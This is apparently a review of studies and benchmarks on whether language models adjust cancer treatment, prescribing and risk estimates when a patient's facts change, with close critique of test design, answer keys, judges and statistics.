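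The edit gives the HER2 result only as "negative", so the best answer might be to ask for the staining grade. The College of American Pathologists' *HER2 Testing in Breast Cancer* (2023) advises laboratories to report the grade along with the interpretation, because doctors need it to identify patients who can have T-DXd.

The search pattern can also leave the chart contradicting itself. It finds "HER2" only when "positive" or a plus sign follows, with at most one space or hyphen between them. A line such as "HER2 IHC 3+", which reports the strongest staining grade, would stay unchanged. The chart would then list the tumour as negative in one place and strongly positive in another. A careful oncologist would suspect a clerical error and check with the laboratory before stopping an effective drug. A model that did the same, and kept its recommendations in the meantime, could score 0.

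### Edits that make no medical sense

Contradictions of this kind are probably more common after the surgery edits. One such edit deletes an operation from the list of procedures, but a later clinic note may still describe the patient as "post-op". According to the catalogue, the model should also mention that the operation is "no longer documented", which is odd because a model given only the edited chart cannot determine that an entry was deleted.

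Another edit adds an operation to the chart. In some charts, the program added surgery meant to cure the patient even though the cancer had already spread to other organs. Three medical professionals reviewed 100 answers, 49 of them to surgery edits. At least one reviewer marked the scenario as medically incoherent in 29 of those 49, compared with 8 of the other 51. An answer that pointed out the problem and rightly kept the original advice scored 0, so the top surgery score of 0.172 can't be read as a 17% success rate.

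Turk argues that the failure remains when the incoherent cases are left out. Human reviewers gave the remaining 20 answers, between one and five per model, an average score of 0.10. This suggests that the models seldom respond to a plausible surgery edit either. But 20 answers are too few to compare the models, and Turk has not yet checked how many of the edited charts still mention or imply the original facts elsewhere.

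The judge's marks are also somewhat noisy. Its agreement with the human majority, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.67 for biomarker changes but only 0.16 for surgery and 0.07 for deleted biomarkers. Kappa tends to be low when nearly every answer gets the same mark, as in the surgery cases. The average marks for those cases were almost identical (0.10 from the judge and 0.09 from the reviewers). The average for a type of edit is therefore more reliable than the mark for any one patient.

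Turk planned to fix the test by no longer inserting curative surgery into the charts of patients whose cancer had spread, which is clearly right. He also planned to give half a point to a model that points out an incoherent scenario and keeps its advice. That still penalises the correct response, and it would be simpler to discard such cases.

### When models fetch the chart themselves

In the main test, each model received the whole chart at once. Turk repeated 100 of the surgery edits, but this time the model started with no chart and requested sections such as procedures, medications or laboratory results. The models made seven or eight requests per case on average and looked at the procedures about equally often.

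| Model | Whole chart | Chart by section |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.070 | 0.273 |
| GPT-5 | 0.065 | 0.235 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.115 | 0.235 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.170 | 0.230 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.135 | 0.160 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

Five of the six models improved, but about two-thirds of the total gain came from half marks given to answers that acknowledged the surgical history without changing the treatment. Fully correct answers rose from 20 to 38 out of about 600.

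It's not clear why the sections helped. A missing operation may be easier to notice in a short list of procedures than in a chart of 13,000 words. But the software cut each section off at 8 kilobytes, which could have removed some of the notes that contradicted the edit. In that case, the models did better because the charts were more consistent, not because the models were better at noticing contradictions. Turk proposes a control in which each model receives the same extracts without having to request them.

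GPT-5.4 read much the same sections as the others but did not improve. Turk takes this as a sign, though not proof, that its problem is responding to information rather than finding it. Caution about incoherent charts could produce the same result, but it would not easily explain why GPT-5.4 also scored lowest when the edit added a failed treatment, since incoherent scenarios were much rarer outside the surgery cases.

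### Whether responsiveness reverses the ranking

Turk's most prominent claim is that the models rank in nearly opposite orders on his score and on an older one, the Consensus Match Score, which compares recommendations with those of the expert panel:

0.6 × strong + 0.2 × tacit + 0.15 × (1 − rejected) + 0.05 × extra

Here "strong" and "tacit" are the shares of clearly and tacitly agreed treatments that the model recommends. "Rejected" is how often it recommends something the experts ruled out, and "extra" rates how plausible its other suggestions are. A model could score well by proposing the standard treatment for each cancer without reading much of the chart.

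The table gives both scores and three variations. In the main results, GPT-5.4 judges the other five models, and Claude Opus 4.7, a stricter judge, grades only GPT-5.4. One variation uses Opus to judge every model. The other two, in the last two columns, are the share of fully correct answers in the main results and an average that weights four types of edit equally and leaves out the five changes of stage.

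| Model | Consensus | Sensitivity | Opus as only judge | Fully correct | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.610 | 0.427 | 0.359 | 36.0% | 0.443 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.595 | 0.432 | 0.372 | 34.1% | 0.432 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.575 | 0.394 | 0.341 | 32.8% | 0.383 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.575 | 0.309 | 0.314 | 21.3% | 0.335 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.548 | 0.439 | 0.391 | 33.1% | 0.427 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.480 | 0.473 | 0.428 | 35.4% | 0.440 |

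The rank correlation between the two main scores is −0.49, where −1 would be a complete reversal. With only six models, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation at least this strong, positive or negative, 36% of the time (p = 0.36). Turk acknowledges this and claims the reversal only for these six models.

Even as a description, the correlation depends on how the score is calculated. Grok comes first partly because it gets many half marks. If only fully correct answers count, GPT-5 leads on both measures and the correlation becomes +0.26. Weighting the four types of edit equally gives the same order and the same correlation.

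GPT-5.4 comes last in every version, but its margin shrinks when all the models have the same judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which has the same consensus score, leads it by 8.5 points in the main results but by only 2.7 when Opus judges both. Turk gives no error bars, and chance might explain a 2.7-point gap, so GPT-5.4's last place may not be firm evidence that two models with equal consensus scores can differ in responsiveness.

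A larger study supports the point that an overall score can hide a difference in safety. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models released up to April 2026 on 2,005 cancer decisions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made unsafe commitments, such as acting when they should have asked for missing information, three to five times as often as the other seven, without scoring higher overall. The study didn't use edited charts, so it can't show whether these newer models would respond better to a changed fact.

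### Comparing mutations instead of editing

Some cancer drugs work by blocking one faulty protein, and a further mutation in that protein can make the drug useless. Imatinib, for example, blocks the protein ABL1 in chronic myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, but it does not work against ABL1 with the T315I mutation. In a November 2026 study, Ashrafi and Daneshjou collected 1,464 cases in which a mutation makes the cancer resistant to the proposed drug, according to one of five expert databases.

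Each case is a few lines long and describes a 62-year-old patient whose cancer has spread. It names the cancer, the mutation found by testing, and the drug the tumour board is considering. The model has to say whether the drug suits the mutation. The controls have the same wording, but their mutations make the tumour respond to the drug, according to the database.

Building such cases from a database can introduce errors that cause a model's correct answer to be marked wrong. One database records that *secondary* mutations in the gene BRCA1 may cause resistance to drugs like olaparib. A program that extracts only the gene, the drug and the word "resistance" would record that a BRCA1 mutation rules out olaparib, when such a mutation is the reason to prescribe it. Similarly, a simple extraction would rule out ponatinib for patients with the T315I mutation, although the FDA lists leukaemia with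 that mutation among the drug's approved uses.

Ashrafi and Daneshjou therefore removed entries that name a gene but no particular mutation, and entries with qualifiers such as "secondary" or "acquired". This cut one database's resistance cases from 88 to 20 and another's from 1,731 to 998. ClinPivot also takes its reference answers from database links, so it could have the same kind of error.

### Approval rates and matched differences

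The main results use 312 resistance cases and 418 controls from the CIViC database. As before, "approved" covers both "strongly recommend" and "consider". The first three columns of figures are percentages, and the last is in percentage points.

| Model | Resistance cases approved | Strongly recommended | Controls approved | Matched difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 23.7 | 4.5 | 70.1 | 39.7 |
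| GPT-5 | 21.8 | 11.9 | 68.2 | 38.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.5 | 20.8 | 69.4 | 35.9 |
| o4-mini | 21.8 | 13.8 | 61.7 | 29.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.6 | 22.8 | 79.4 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.3 | 8.0 | 71.1 | 21.8 |
| GPT-4o | 54.2 | 5.8 | 79.9 | 16.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72.4 | 15.4 | 86.8 | 5.3 |
| MedGemma 4B | 34.6 | 26.3 | 58.9 | 4.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81.4 | 19.2 | 82.3 | −2.1 |

Qwen approved resistance cases and controls almost equally often, and it answered "do not recommend" in only 2% of the resistance cases. The 95% range for its matched difference runs from −15 to +4 points, so Qwen may have a slight ability to tell the cases apart that the test could not detect.

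MedGemma 4B's apparent response to resistance mutations depended on the choice of controls. It approved treatment 24 percentage points less often in resistance cases than in controls. The difference was still 23 points when Ashrafi and Daneshjou compared only cases with equally strong evidence, but it fell to 4.1 points, with a range that includes zero, when they also required the same gene. MedGemma had probably learned that drugs for certain well-known genes tend to work, and paid little attention to the particular mutation.

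A model with a large matched difference can still be unsafe. GPT-5 separates the two groups much better than GPT-4o, but it strongly recommends a resisted drug twice as often, because GPT-4o mostly answers "consider". Whether "consider" is a mistake depends on the patient. If the only evidence of resistance comes from cells in a dish, a doctor might reasonably still discuss the drug or look for a clinical trial.

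Models may also handle such intermediate cases badly. *OpenMTB-Audit* (Ashrafi, Luo and colleagues, 2026) included 60 invented lung cancer patients whose mutation suited the proposed drug but who were very frail or had already had many treatments. The right label was "partially supported", meaning that an oncologist should review the plan first. With a detailed checklist in the prompt, GPT-4o never chose that label. It called the drug fully supported for 31 patients and unsupported for the other 29. The study tested only GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both from 2024, so newer models may do better.

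The models' age also explains much of their order in the main table. OpenAI's models seemed to trail Anthropic's and Google's before Ashrafi and Daneshjou added GPT-5 in October 2026. GPT-5 is level with Claude Opus 5, so the earlier gap was due more to the models' age than to which company made them.

### How much depends on the database

The researchers ran three models on all five databases, and the share of resisted drugs that the models approved varied widely. "Laboratory only" is the share of resistance cases whose evidence comes only from experiments outside patients.

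| Database | Resistance cases | Laboratory only | GPT-4.1 approved | GPT-4o approved | GPT-4o-mini approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIViC | 312 | 46% | 35.3% | 54.2% | 72.4% |
| JAX-CKB | 998 | 87% | 33.1% | 50.3% | 69.5% |
| CGI | 113 | 21% | 8.8% | 33.6% | 43.4% |
| MOAlmanac | 20 | 40% | 15.0% | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| OncoKB | 21 | 76% | 4.8% | 38.1% | 61.9% |

Other companies' models vary in the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved the treatment in 29.5% of the resistance cases in CIViC and 14.2% of those in CGI. For Claude Opus 5, the rates were 23.7% and 6.2%.

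Similar approval rates for resistance cases can also hide differences in how well a model distinguishes them from controls. GPT-4.1 approved about a third of the resistance cases in both CIViC and JAX-CKB. After matching for strength of evidence, it approved controls 26 percentage points more often than resistance cases in CIViC, but 3 points less often in JAX-CKB. Its JAX-CKB answers therefore don't show that it could tell resistance from response.

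Part of the explanation is the strength of the evidence. Claude Opus 5's difference in CIViC was 60 points where the resistance finding came from clinical studies, 51 where it came from case reports and 21 where it came only from laboratory work. Ashrafi and Daneshjou doubt that models are sensibly discounting weak findings, because the controls at the lowest level also rest on laboratory work and models still approved them more often. But sensible discounting would also produce a small difference, since a model that gave little weight to laboratory findings would treat resistance cases and controls more alike. Such a model should answer "insufficient evidence" for both, whereas approving the drug for both would suggest that the model is simply agreeable.

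The databases also disagree. OncoKB has an assessment for 175 of CIViC's 312 resistance cases and confirms resistance in only 41. On those 41, o4-mini approved none of the drugs, and GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash approved one each. Many of the apparent failures in the full set may therefore be cases that experts would dispute or that few people have heard of. However, the 41 cases cover just eight genes, and Qwen still approved the drug in 95% of them, while Claude Haiku 4.5 *strongly* recommended it in 39%.

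No clinician answered any of the cases, so it's hard to say what approval rate a good oncologist would have. OpenMTB-Audit, whose labels also come from rules and public databases, suggests where oncologists might disagree. Two oncologists independently labelled 50 of its cases, and they differed mostly over whether a case lacked information needed to judge the drug or only raised a question about how best to treat the patient. The researchers chose many of those cases because AI systems disagreed on them, so oncologists would probably differ less often on an ordinary sample.

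### A measure chosen after the results

Ashrafi and Daneshjou registered an analysis plan on 31 August 2026, before they ran any model on these cases. They divided the genes into two halves, one for exploration and one for the real test, and planned to compare resistance cases with controls for the same gene and drug. The plan's main outcome was approval. Later that day, after looking at the exploratory half, they changed it to strong recommendation, reasoning that "consider" is sometimes defensible.

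In the planned test, eight of the nine models strongly recommended the drug less often in the resistance cases, as expected, but the difference was statistically significant for only three: Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers disclose that they chose the matched difference after seeing these results, and they call every result based on it exploratory.

Researchers who choose a measure late may favor, even unintentionally, the one that gives the clearest results. The plan kept approval as a secondary outcome, which can be used as a check. Claude Opus 5 approved the drug 43 points less often in the resistance cases and o4-mini 36 points less often, compared with matched differences of 39.7 and 29.0. The conclusion that these two models respond to resistance mutations therefore doesn't depend on the late choice. The results in the middle of the table are less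 certain. GPT-4.1's matched difference falls from 21.8 points to 6.3 in the half of the genes set aside for the test, with a range that includes zero.

### What each design can show

An edited chart keeps the patient the same, so if a model stops recommending trastuzumab after the HER2 edit, a different cancer, age or medical history cannot explain the change. The model also has to find the fact in a long record and propose the drugs itself, as it would in a hospital. Matched cases test neither ability, because each one states the mutation and the drug in a few lines. They also cannot show that a model would have approved a particular drug without the resistance mutation, because they give an average over cases that may differ in the drug or the type of cancer, and a model may reject some drugs simply because nobody uses them for that cancer.

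The matched cases contain no leftover notes that contradict the mutation, so a model that keeps the original treatment cannot be responding sensibly to a contradictory chart. The controls also make it possible to detect a model that approves everything, as Qwen does. Turk has no equivalent control. He did not run the unedited charts twice, so a model that recommends trastuzumab only some of the time could drop it after the edit by chance.

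A tester could combine the two designs fairly easily in short cases by keeping the cancer, gene and drug the same and replacing a mutation that responds to the drug with one that resists it. These cases would have no other notes to contradict the new mutation, and the tester could check whether the model changed its answer between the two versions. A full chart would take more work, because a clinician would have to correct every note that mentions the old result and confirm that the new history is medically possible.

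## Prescribing from consultations and real patient records

The mutation cases state the decisive fact in a line or two. In practice, a patient may mention heart trouble halfway through a conversation about back pain, or a hospital record may list an allergy above several days of blood tests and orders. Researchers have tested models in simulated consultations, on hospital and general-practice records, and in clinics where staff could follow the model's advice. These tests are closer to real prescribing, but the right answer is harder to determine.

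### Risks inside a simulated consultation

Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) based *RxSafeBench* on a database of drug risks that they collected from medical websites. The database holds 6,725 contraindications, 28,781 drug interactions and 14,906 pairs of a drug and a condition it treats. A language model then wrote conversations between a doctor and a patient, each built around one contraindication or interaction. The model under test reads a conversation and picks one of three drugs. One is unrelated to the symptoms, one treats them but is unsafe for this patient (the banned drug), and one treats them safely.

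Patients can state a risk explicitly or only imply it. Zhao and colleagues mention pregabalin, a nerve pain drug that a model might recommend while overlooking the patient's heart disease. A patient could say that she has heart failure, or mention only that her ankles swell and that she takes water tablets.

The final test has 1,063 contraindication cases and 1,380 interaction cases. All figures in the table are percentages of correct answers.

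| Model | Contraindications | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 46.0 | 27.1 |
| ChatGLM-Turbo | 45.8 | 29.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.6 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 | 30.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34.0 | 23.7 |
| Mean of all eight | 44.2 | 28.2 |

Seven of the eight models scored below the 33% expected from random guessing on the interaction cases, so something must have drawn them to a wrong option, most likely the banned drug. If the models always rejected the unrelated drug, they picked the banned one in about 72% of these cases. But the paper doesn't break down the wrong answers, so we don't know how often the models avoided the banned drug.

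The answer key could also be at fault. The "safe" option is another drug for the same condition for which the database does not list the risk, so a drug can count as safe just because the database is incomplete. If the database listed the interaction with warfarin for ibuprofen but not for a rarer painkiller of the same type, the test would treat the rarer one as safe. GPT-4, not a panel of doctors, screened the cases for realism and correctness. The smallest Llama model also beat one almost nine times its size by more than 10 points on contraindications, which is hard to explain if the scores mainly reflect medical knowledge.

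Zhao and colleagues conclude that models struggle most when a risk is implied. They don't test this directly, because they report scores by type of risk and medical department, not by how openly the patient mentions the problem. Models did worse on interactions than on contraindications, but the two differ in more than how openly the risk is mentioned. As in ClinPivot, doctors may still prescribe some of the "unsafe" drugs with monitoring.

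RxSafeBench gives the model a finished conversation, whereas a doctor has to ask the questions. In *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 12 models interviewed simulated patients based on real hospital records, with a limit on the interview's length. GPT-5.5 left out the patient's past medical history in 93% of consultations and Claude 4.6 Sonnet in 66%. When a patient gave an uncertain answer, nearly every model failed to follow it up in about 90% of consultations or more. Even a model that knows the drugs well will miss many reasons to avoid one if it doesn't ask about earlier illnesses.

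Better interviews might not be enough, though. Niu and colleagues looked separately at 190 cases in which the conversation had brought out enough information. Diagnosis scores were higher in these cases by 0.15 to 0.28 on a five-point scale, but medication safety scores barely differed (from 0.02 lower to 0.08 higher).

### Stopping a hospital record at the moment of prescribing

*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) has 1,547 questions made from the records of 584 patients in MIMIC-IV, the American hospital collection that Du and colleagues also used. Each question stops the record at a moment when a doctor ordered one or more drugs. It gives the model the patient's history, allergies and home medicines, followed by a timeline of tests, scans, procedures and earlier orders. The model must select every appropriate drug from a list that gives doses and routes. The list contains the drugs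 the doctor ordered (two on average) and five wrong options. The median question is about 3,100 tokens long, 13 times the length of a typical MedQA question.

The researchers created the wrong options by altering the reasoning behind the real order. In one example, the patient has pneumonia, a penicillin allergy and kidney failure, like the woman described earlier, and the right choice is levofloxacin. A language model writes out the steps leading to this choice, then ignores or changes one of them. If it ignores the allergy, amoxicillin-clavulanate becomes the natural choice, so that drug goes on the list as a wrong option. The list leaves out nitrofurantoin because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone, so a model could reject it without reading the record.

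Many of the wrong options are therefore original drugs that a single fact about the patient rules out. Others are wrong because they belong to another stage of the illness or treat a problem that doesn't need treatment yet. The published scores don't separate these kinds of wrong option, so we can't calculate an avoidance rate from them.

A physician reviewed 95 of the more than 7,700 wrong options, from 19 questions, and judged 92 clearly inappropriate, three debatable and none appropriate. That is a good result for automatically generated options, although only one person checked them and the sample was small. If the same share of all the wrong options (3.2%) is debatable and they are spread at random, about 15% of the questions contain at least one.

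The table shows how often a model selected exactly the right set of drugs (exact match), what share of the drugs it selected were right (precision), and what share of the right drugs it selected (recall). All figures are percentages.

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.7 | 80.4 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 47.9 | 79.2 | 70.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.1 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
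| Qwen3.6 27B | 40.0 | 74.2 | 75.3 |
| GPT-4o | 21.7 | 57.9 | 68.3 |
| MedGemma 27B | 16.7 | 55.3 | 68.5 |
| Random selection | 1.1 | 26.7 | 50.0 |

GPT-5 had the best exact match, 48.7%, but a failed question isn't necessarily an unsafe prescription, because a model also fails if it leaves out one of the drugs the doctor ordered. GPT-5 correctly answered 69.2% of questions with one right option, but only 6.0% of those with seven or more. Precision, the share of a model's selections that are right, is closer to a measure of safety. On an average question, about a fifth of GPT-5's selections were wrong. GPT-5 did much better than GPT-4o, so RxSafeBench's scores for GPT-4 and other older models may no longer apply.

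RxEval also gives a rough idea of whether a longer record makes a constraint harder to use. The timeline has about 8 events early in a hospital stay and about 31 late in the stay. From early to late, F1 fell from 69.7 to 64.0 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only from 77.8 to 76.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and it didn't fall for GPT-5. Late questions may differ in other ways, such as the drugs involved, but the extra length doesn't seem to hurt the strongest models badly.

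The models still make simple mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro selected concentrated glucose for a patient whose blood sugar was already raised, and GPT-5.4 selected enoxaparin, a blood thinner, for a patient with a recorded allergy to heparin. Chen, Jiang and colleagues say that avoiding the enoxaparin error takes no reasoning, but it does require knowing that enoxaparin is a form of heparin. Still, many allergy errors seem to come from overlooking the allergy list, since repeating it at the end of the prompt corrected most of them in two Gemini models.

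In other cases, the model had to infer the constraint. GPT-5.4 selected intravenous magnesium sulfate, which the kidneys clear, for a patient with a creatinine of 2.3 mg/dL. It had the blood test result but did not conclude that the kidneys were impaired. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show how common each kind of error is.

### Whether the doctor's order is the right answer

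Real orders are useful as reference answers because someone responsible for the patient made the decision. RxEval also avoids one of ClinPivot's problems. The wrong options in RxEval are supposed to be clearly wrong for the patient, so they should not include a second good drug that the doctor didn't choose.

But doctors make mistakes, and they often act on things that the record doesn't contain. To reduce this problem, Chen, Jiang and colleagues had a language model check whether the record justified each order, and dropped the cases that failed. Only 1,547 of 11,257 candidate moments remained after the sampling and checks. The remaining orders are easier to defend, but they are also ones that a model in the GPT-5 series could explain, since the researchers used that series throughout. This may have given GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 an advantage, though probably not a large one, because Gemini 3.1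 Pro has the best F1. The physician checked the wrong options but not the real orders.

Agreement with doctors is also a poor measure of safety. Niu and colleagues compared the models' medication plans with the drugs in the patients' records. MedGemma 27B had one of the closest matches, with an F1 of 0.327, but the AI judge found only 61% of its plans free of unsafe drug use. GPT-5 matched the records less closely, with an F1 of 0.291, but the AI judge found 91% of its plans free of unsafe drug use.

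*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* tried to find reference answers in the coded records of British general practices, but abandoned the attempt. Within three months, 30.8% of medications had changed after medication reviews in which staff recorded a problem, and 30.2% had changed after reviews in which they recorded none. A later change of prescription is therefore almost no indication of whether the original one was a mistake.

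Expert safety rules did better, but not well enough to replace a clinician. The reviewing clinician agreed with the rules on 51 of 73 flagged patients. The clinician agreed on all six patients with heart failure who took verapamil or diltiazem, heart drugs that can worsen the condition, but on only five of ten patients on methotrexate who seemed to lack liver tests. A test built from such rules would be more reliable if it used only rules about drugs that can worsen a patient's condition.

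### Medication reviews for 277 patients

The NHS researchers therefore asked an experienced clinician to judge the model's output for each patient. The model, gpt-oss-120b, was released in August 2025 and also screened ClinPivot's cases. It read the coded histories of 277 adults in Cheshire and Merseyside, but no free-text notes, then listed problems with their medicines and proposed what to do about them. The researchers deliberately included many patients with complex histories.

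The clinician found that 206 of the 277 patients needed a change. The model flagged all 206, a sensitivity of 100%, and correctly cleared 59 of the other 71. It identified every problem correctly in 121 of the 206, and also proposed the right action in 71 of those 121. Including the 59 patients it cleared, 130 of its 277 reviews (46.9%) were fully correct. Among patients who needed a change, 71 of 206 reviews (34%) were fully correct.

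Reviews were worse for patients who took more medicines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.83 for patients on at most four medicines and 0.65 for those on 15 or more. Scores were also lower for older patients and those with more illnesses, but these patients tend to take more medicines, and the researchers could not separate the three effects.

They found 178 failures and sorted them by cause.

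| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on uncertain information | 51 | Stopping a contraceptive because of a pregnancy recorded five months earlier, without checking whether the woman was still pregnant |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Restarting heart drugs in a very frail woman |
| Misunderstanding how care works in Britain | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate when the patient needed both to make up the dose |
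| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Taking Monomil XL, a heart drug, for an opioid |
| Making a sensible change in an unsafe way | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of gradually |

The researchers conclude that failures to use context outnumber factual errors by six to one, but the ratio depends on how they drew the categories. For instance, the model recommended replacing two perindopril tablets with a single 6 mg tablet, which doesn't exist. They count this as a misunderstanding of British practice, but it could equally be a factual error. If all 30 failures in that category counted as factual errors, the ratio would be a little over two to one. Context would still be the larger problem, but better reference data would fix more of the failures than the six-to-one ratio suggests.

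The frail woman was 80 and had coronary heart disease, heart failure and chronic kidney disease. Nine months earlier, she had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker. The model treated each as an omission and recommended restarting all four. They are standard drugs for her heart conditions, and the advice might have suited a younger, stronger patient. The clinician judged that stopping them was appropriate planning for the end of her life, when extra tablets may do little for her comfort. The constraint here is her frailty, which was in her record. The model also had instructions to consider whether a patient was near the end of life, and to treat missing preventive drugs in very frail patients as needing no action, but it did not apply them to her.

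Most failures would have done little or no harm if a doctor had followed the advice without checking it. A clinician graded 48.3% of them as harmless, 43.5% as causing mild harm and 7.5% as causing moderate harm. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none seemed likely to cause death. The researchers caution that reviews of long-term medicines may carry less risk of severe harm than emergency prescribing.

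In the potentially severe case, a 76-year-old woman with heart failure was taking verapamil. The model correctly identified heart failure as a contraindication and recommended stopping the drug immediately. But she also had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, and the verapamil was controlling her heart rate. A safe plan would have established why she took it and considered an alternative with a specialist before stopping it. A test that scores only whether a model avoids a contraindicated drug would have counted this answer as a success. The instructions may have contributed to the error, because their example of a correct intervention, for a different patient, begins "Stop verapamil immediately".

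The 100% sensitivity may be too high, because the clinician saw the model's output before judging each patient, and people tend to stay close to the first answer they see. The clinician found no problems in the 59 patients the model had cleared. Yet when the researchers ran the model again on patients it had cleared, it flagged them 37% of the time. Those flags may all have been false alarms, but some may have been real problems that the clinician would have noticed without seeing the model's first answer.

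To estimate how much seeing the model's output first influenced the clinician, the researchers calculated how often a fresh run would repeat the model's original verdicts. On that basis, they expected an accuracy of 87.8%. The clinician had agreed with the model in 95.7% of cases, and they take the difference of 7.9 points as the minimum influence. This estimate is indirect. A direct test would need a second clinician to judge the same patients without the output, but the researchers had only a few months of access to the data and few people with permission to see it.

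Their results also come from a small range of models. On an automated version of the score, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.459, MedGemma 27B reached 0.239, and Gemma 3 27B reached 0.196. The secure system that held the records could not run the largest models available at the time, so the 46.9% is not an estimate for the best models of 2025 or late 2026.

### Advice that clinicians could follow

All the tests so far examine only the model's answer. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) studied a tool that staff at 16 clinics in Kenya used with real patients between July and September 2024. The staff were mostly clinical officers, who diagnose and prescribe but are not physicians. They wrote their notes, pressed a button to get comments from GPT-4o, and were free to ignore them. Physicians later reviewed 1,469 of these consultations.

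The researchers found potentially harmful advice in 115 consultations (7.8%) and rated the concern as major in 37 of them. The clinician fully adopted the advice in 25 cases and partly adopted it in 42, together 58% of the 115. Follow-up found no patient harmed as a result. Clinicians acted far less often on the model's helpful advice about risks in their own plans, in about 22% of cases by the researchers' estimate.

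That contrast may be partly an artefact. The researchers re-examined the cases with major concerns and found that in most of them the model had endorsed, or failed to correct, something already in the clinician's notes. In those cases, a clinician who left the plan alone would appear to have adopted harmful advice. Changing a plan takes more effort than keeping it, so the two percentages don't necessarily mean that clinicians find bad advice more persuasive.

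The published causes don't show how often the model missed a constraint. Unsuitable medication was the most common problem, with 54 cases, and six involved an unsafe dose. Agweyu and colleagues don't count allergies, interactions and contraindications separately, so the 54 could include drugs that the patient must not take, but also an antibiotic for an infection that didn't need one, as in one of their examples.

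Missed constraints may also have been rare because the patients were relatively young. Half were between 18 and 39, and only 14 of the 1,469 were 60 or older. Few patients of these ages have failing kidneys or take several long-term medicines. The 7.8% therefore can't be applied to patients like those in the NHS study, where a typical decision involves several constraints at once.

The reviewers also rated the notes clinicians wrote before the model gave its advice, and had a safety concern about 37% of them, most often because of an unsuitable medicine. A benchmark that used these original prescriptions as reference answers would often penalize a model for choosing a better drug.

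A later version of the tool checked notes automatically and showed a red alert for serious concerns. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of this version in 2025, with 103 clinical officers and 9,347 analysed patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for clinician and clinic. Reviewers rated 42 of 1,000 red-alert responses as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 of the 1,000 cases and partly in 573. The trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o. Like the earlier study, the trial did not count missed constraints.

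### Finding the missing base case

Real records contain complications that few writers of test cases would think to invent. One 95-year-old man in the NHS study appeared to be taking two ACE inhibitors, but a comment on the prescription explained that one was a temporary substitute for the other, which was out of stock. A woman with type 1 diabetes had no insulin on her record because a hospital supplied it, and the model recommended starting insulin urgently. In such cases, a model has to judge whether an entry or a gap in the record reflects what the patient is actually taking before it can apply any rule about drugs.

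But a record describes only one version of the patient. If a model rejects amoxicillin-clavulanate for a man with pneumonia and a penicillin allergy, it might have chosen another drug even without the allergy, as in ClinPivot. Comparing him with patients who have no allergy doesn't show whether the allergy changed the model's choice, because they differ from him in many other ways.

The closest thing to a base case in RxEval is a run without the patient profile, in which GPT-5-Mini's exact match fell from 42.7% to 33.2%. The profile includes allergies, earlier illnesses, the reason for admission and the examination findings. Losing any of these could have caused the drop, and the average doesn't show which drugs the model switched to.

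The NHS researchers showed that a controlled change to real records is practical. They added one line to each record, giving the patient's ethnicity as White, Asian or Black, and the average scores hardly differed (0.471 to 0.474). They did not test adding an allergy or a second illness. Adding a constraint is usually easier than deleting one, because a fact deleted in one place may remain elsewhere in the record, as happened in some of Turk's charts. But an added allergy can still contradict the patient's history, for example if the patient took the same drug safely last year.

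RxEval already contains much of what this test would need, because its researchers generated each wrong option from a particular change in the reasoning. For the man with pneumonia, a tester could remove every mention of the penicillin allergy and ask the model to choose one antibiotic. If it chose amoxicillin-clavulanate in that version and levofloxacin in the original, the allergy would be the likely reason for the switch. A physician would first have to confirm that amoxicillin-clavulanate was suitable without the allergy, since the existing review established only that the sampled options were wrong for the original patients.

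## New facts that arrive after the model has given an assessment

In most of the tests so far, the model reads each version of a case afresh, so it sees that the woman with pneumonia once had anaphylaxis after penicillin before it recommends anything. In a conversation, the model has often already made a recommendation when a fact like this comes up. The woman might ask what to take for her chest infection, get the name of a penicillin, and only then mention the reaction. A model that picks levofloxacin from the complete chart won't necessarily switch to it at this point. To test whether it does, a tester has to reveal the reaction only after the model has recommended a drug.

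*What's Up, Doc?* (2025), an analysis of real health conversations with chatbots, describes users who ask for a treatment and disclose more of their medical history later, partly because patients don't always know which details matter.

### Repeated risk estimates in intensive care

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, October 2026) is the most detailed study of revision, though it covers risk estimates rather than drug choices. It used 1,000 intensive-care patients from MIMIC-IV who later went on a ventilator, and matched each with a patient of the same sex, similar age and the same first unit who did not. At up to four points in the first 24 hours, a model received a summary of the patient's measurements and estimated the probability of ventilation within the next day. The 2,000 patients supplied 6,580 summaries, of which 4,580 followed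 an earlier one for the same patient.

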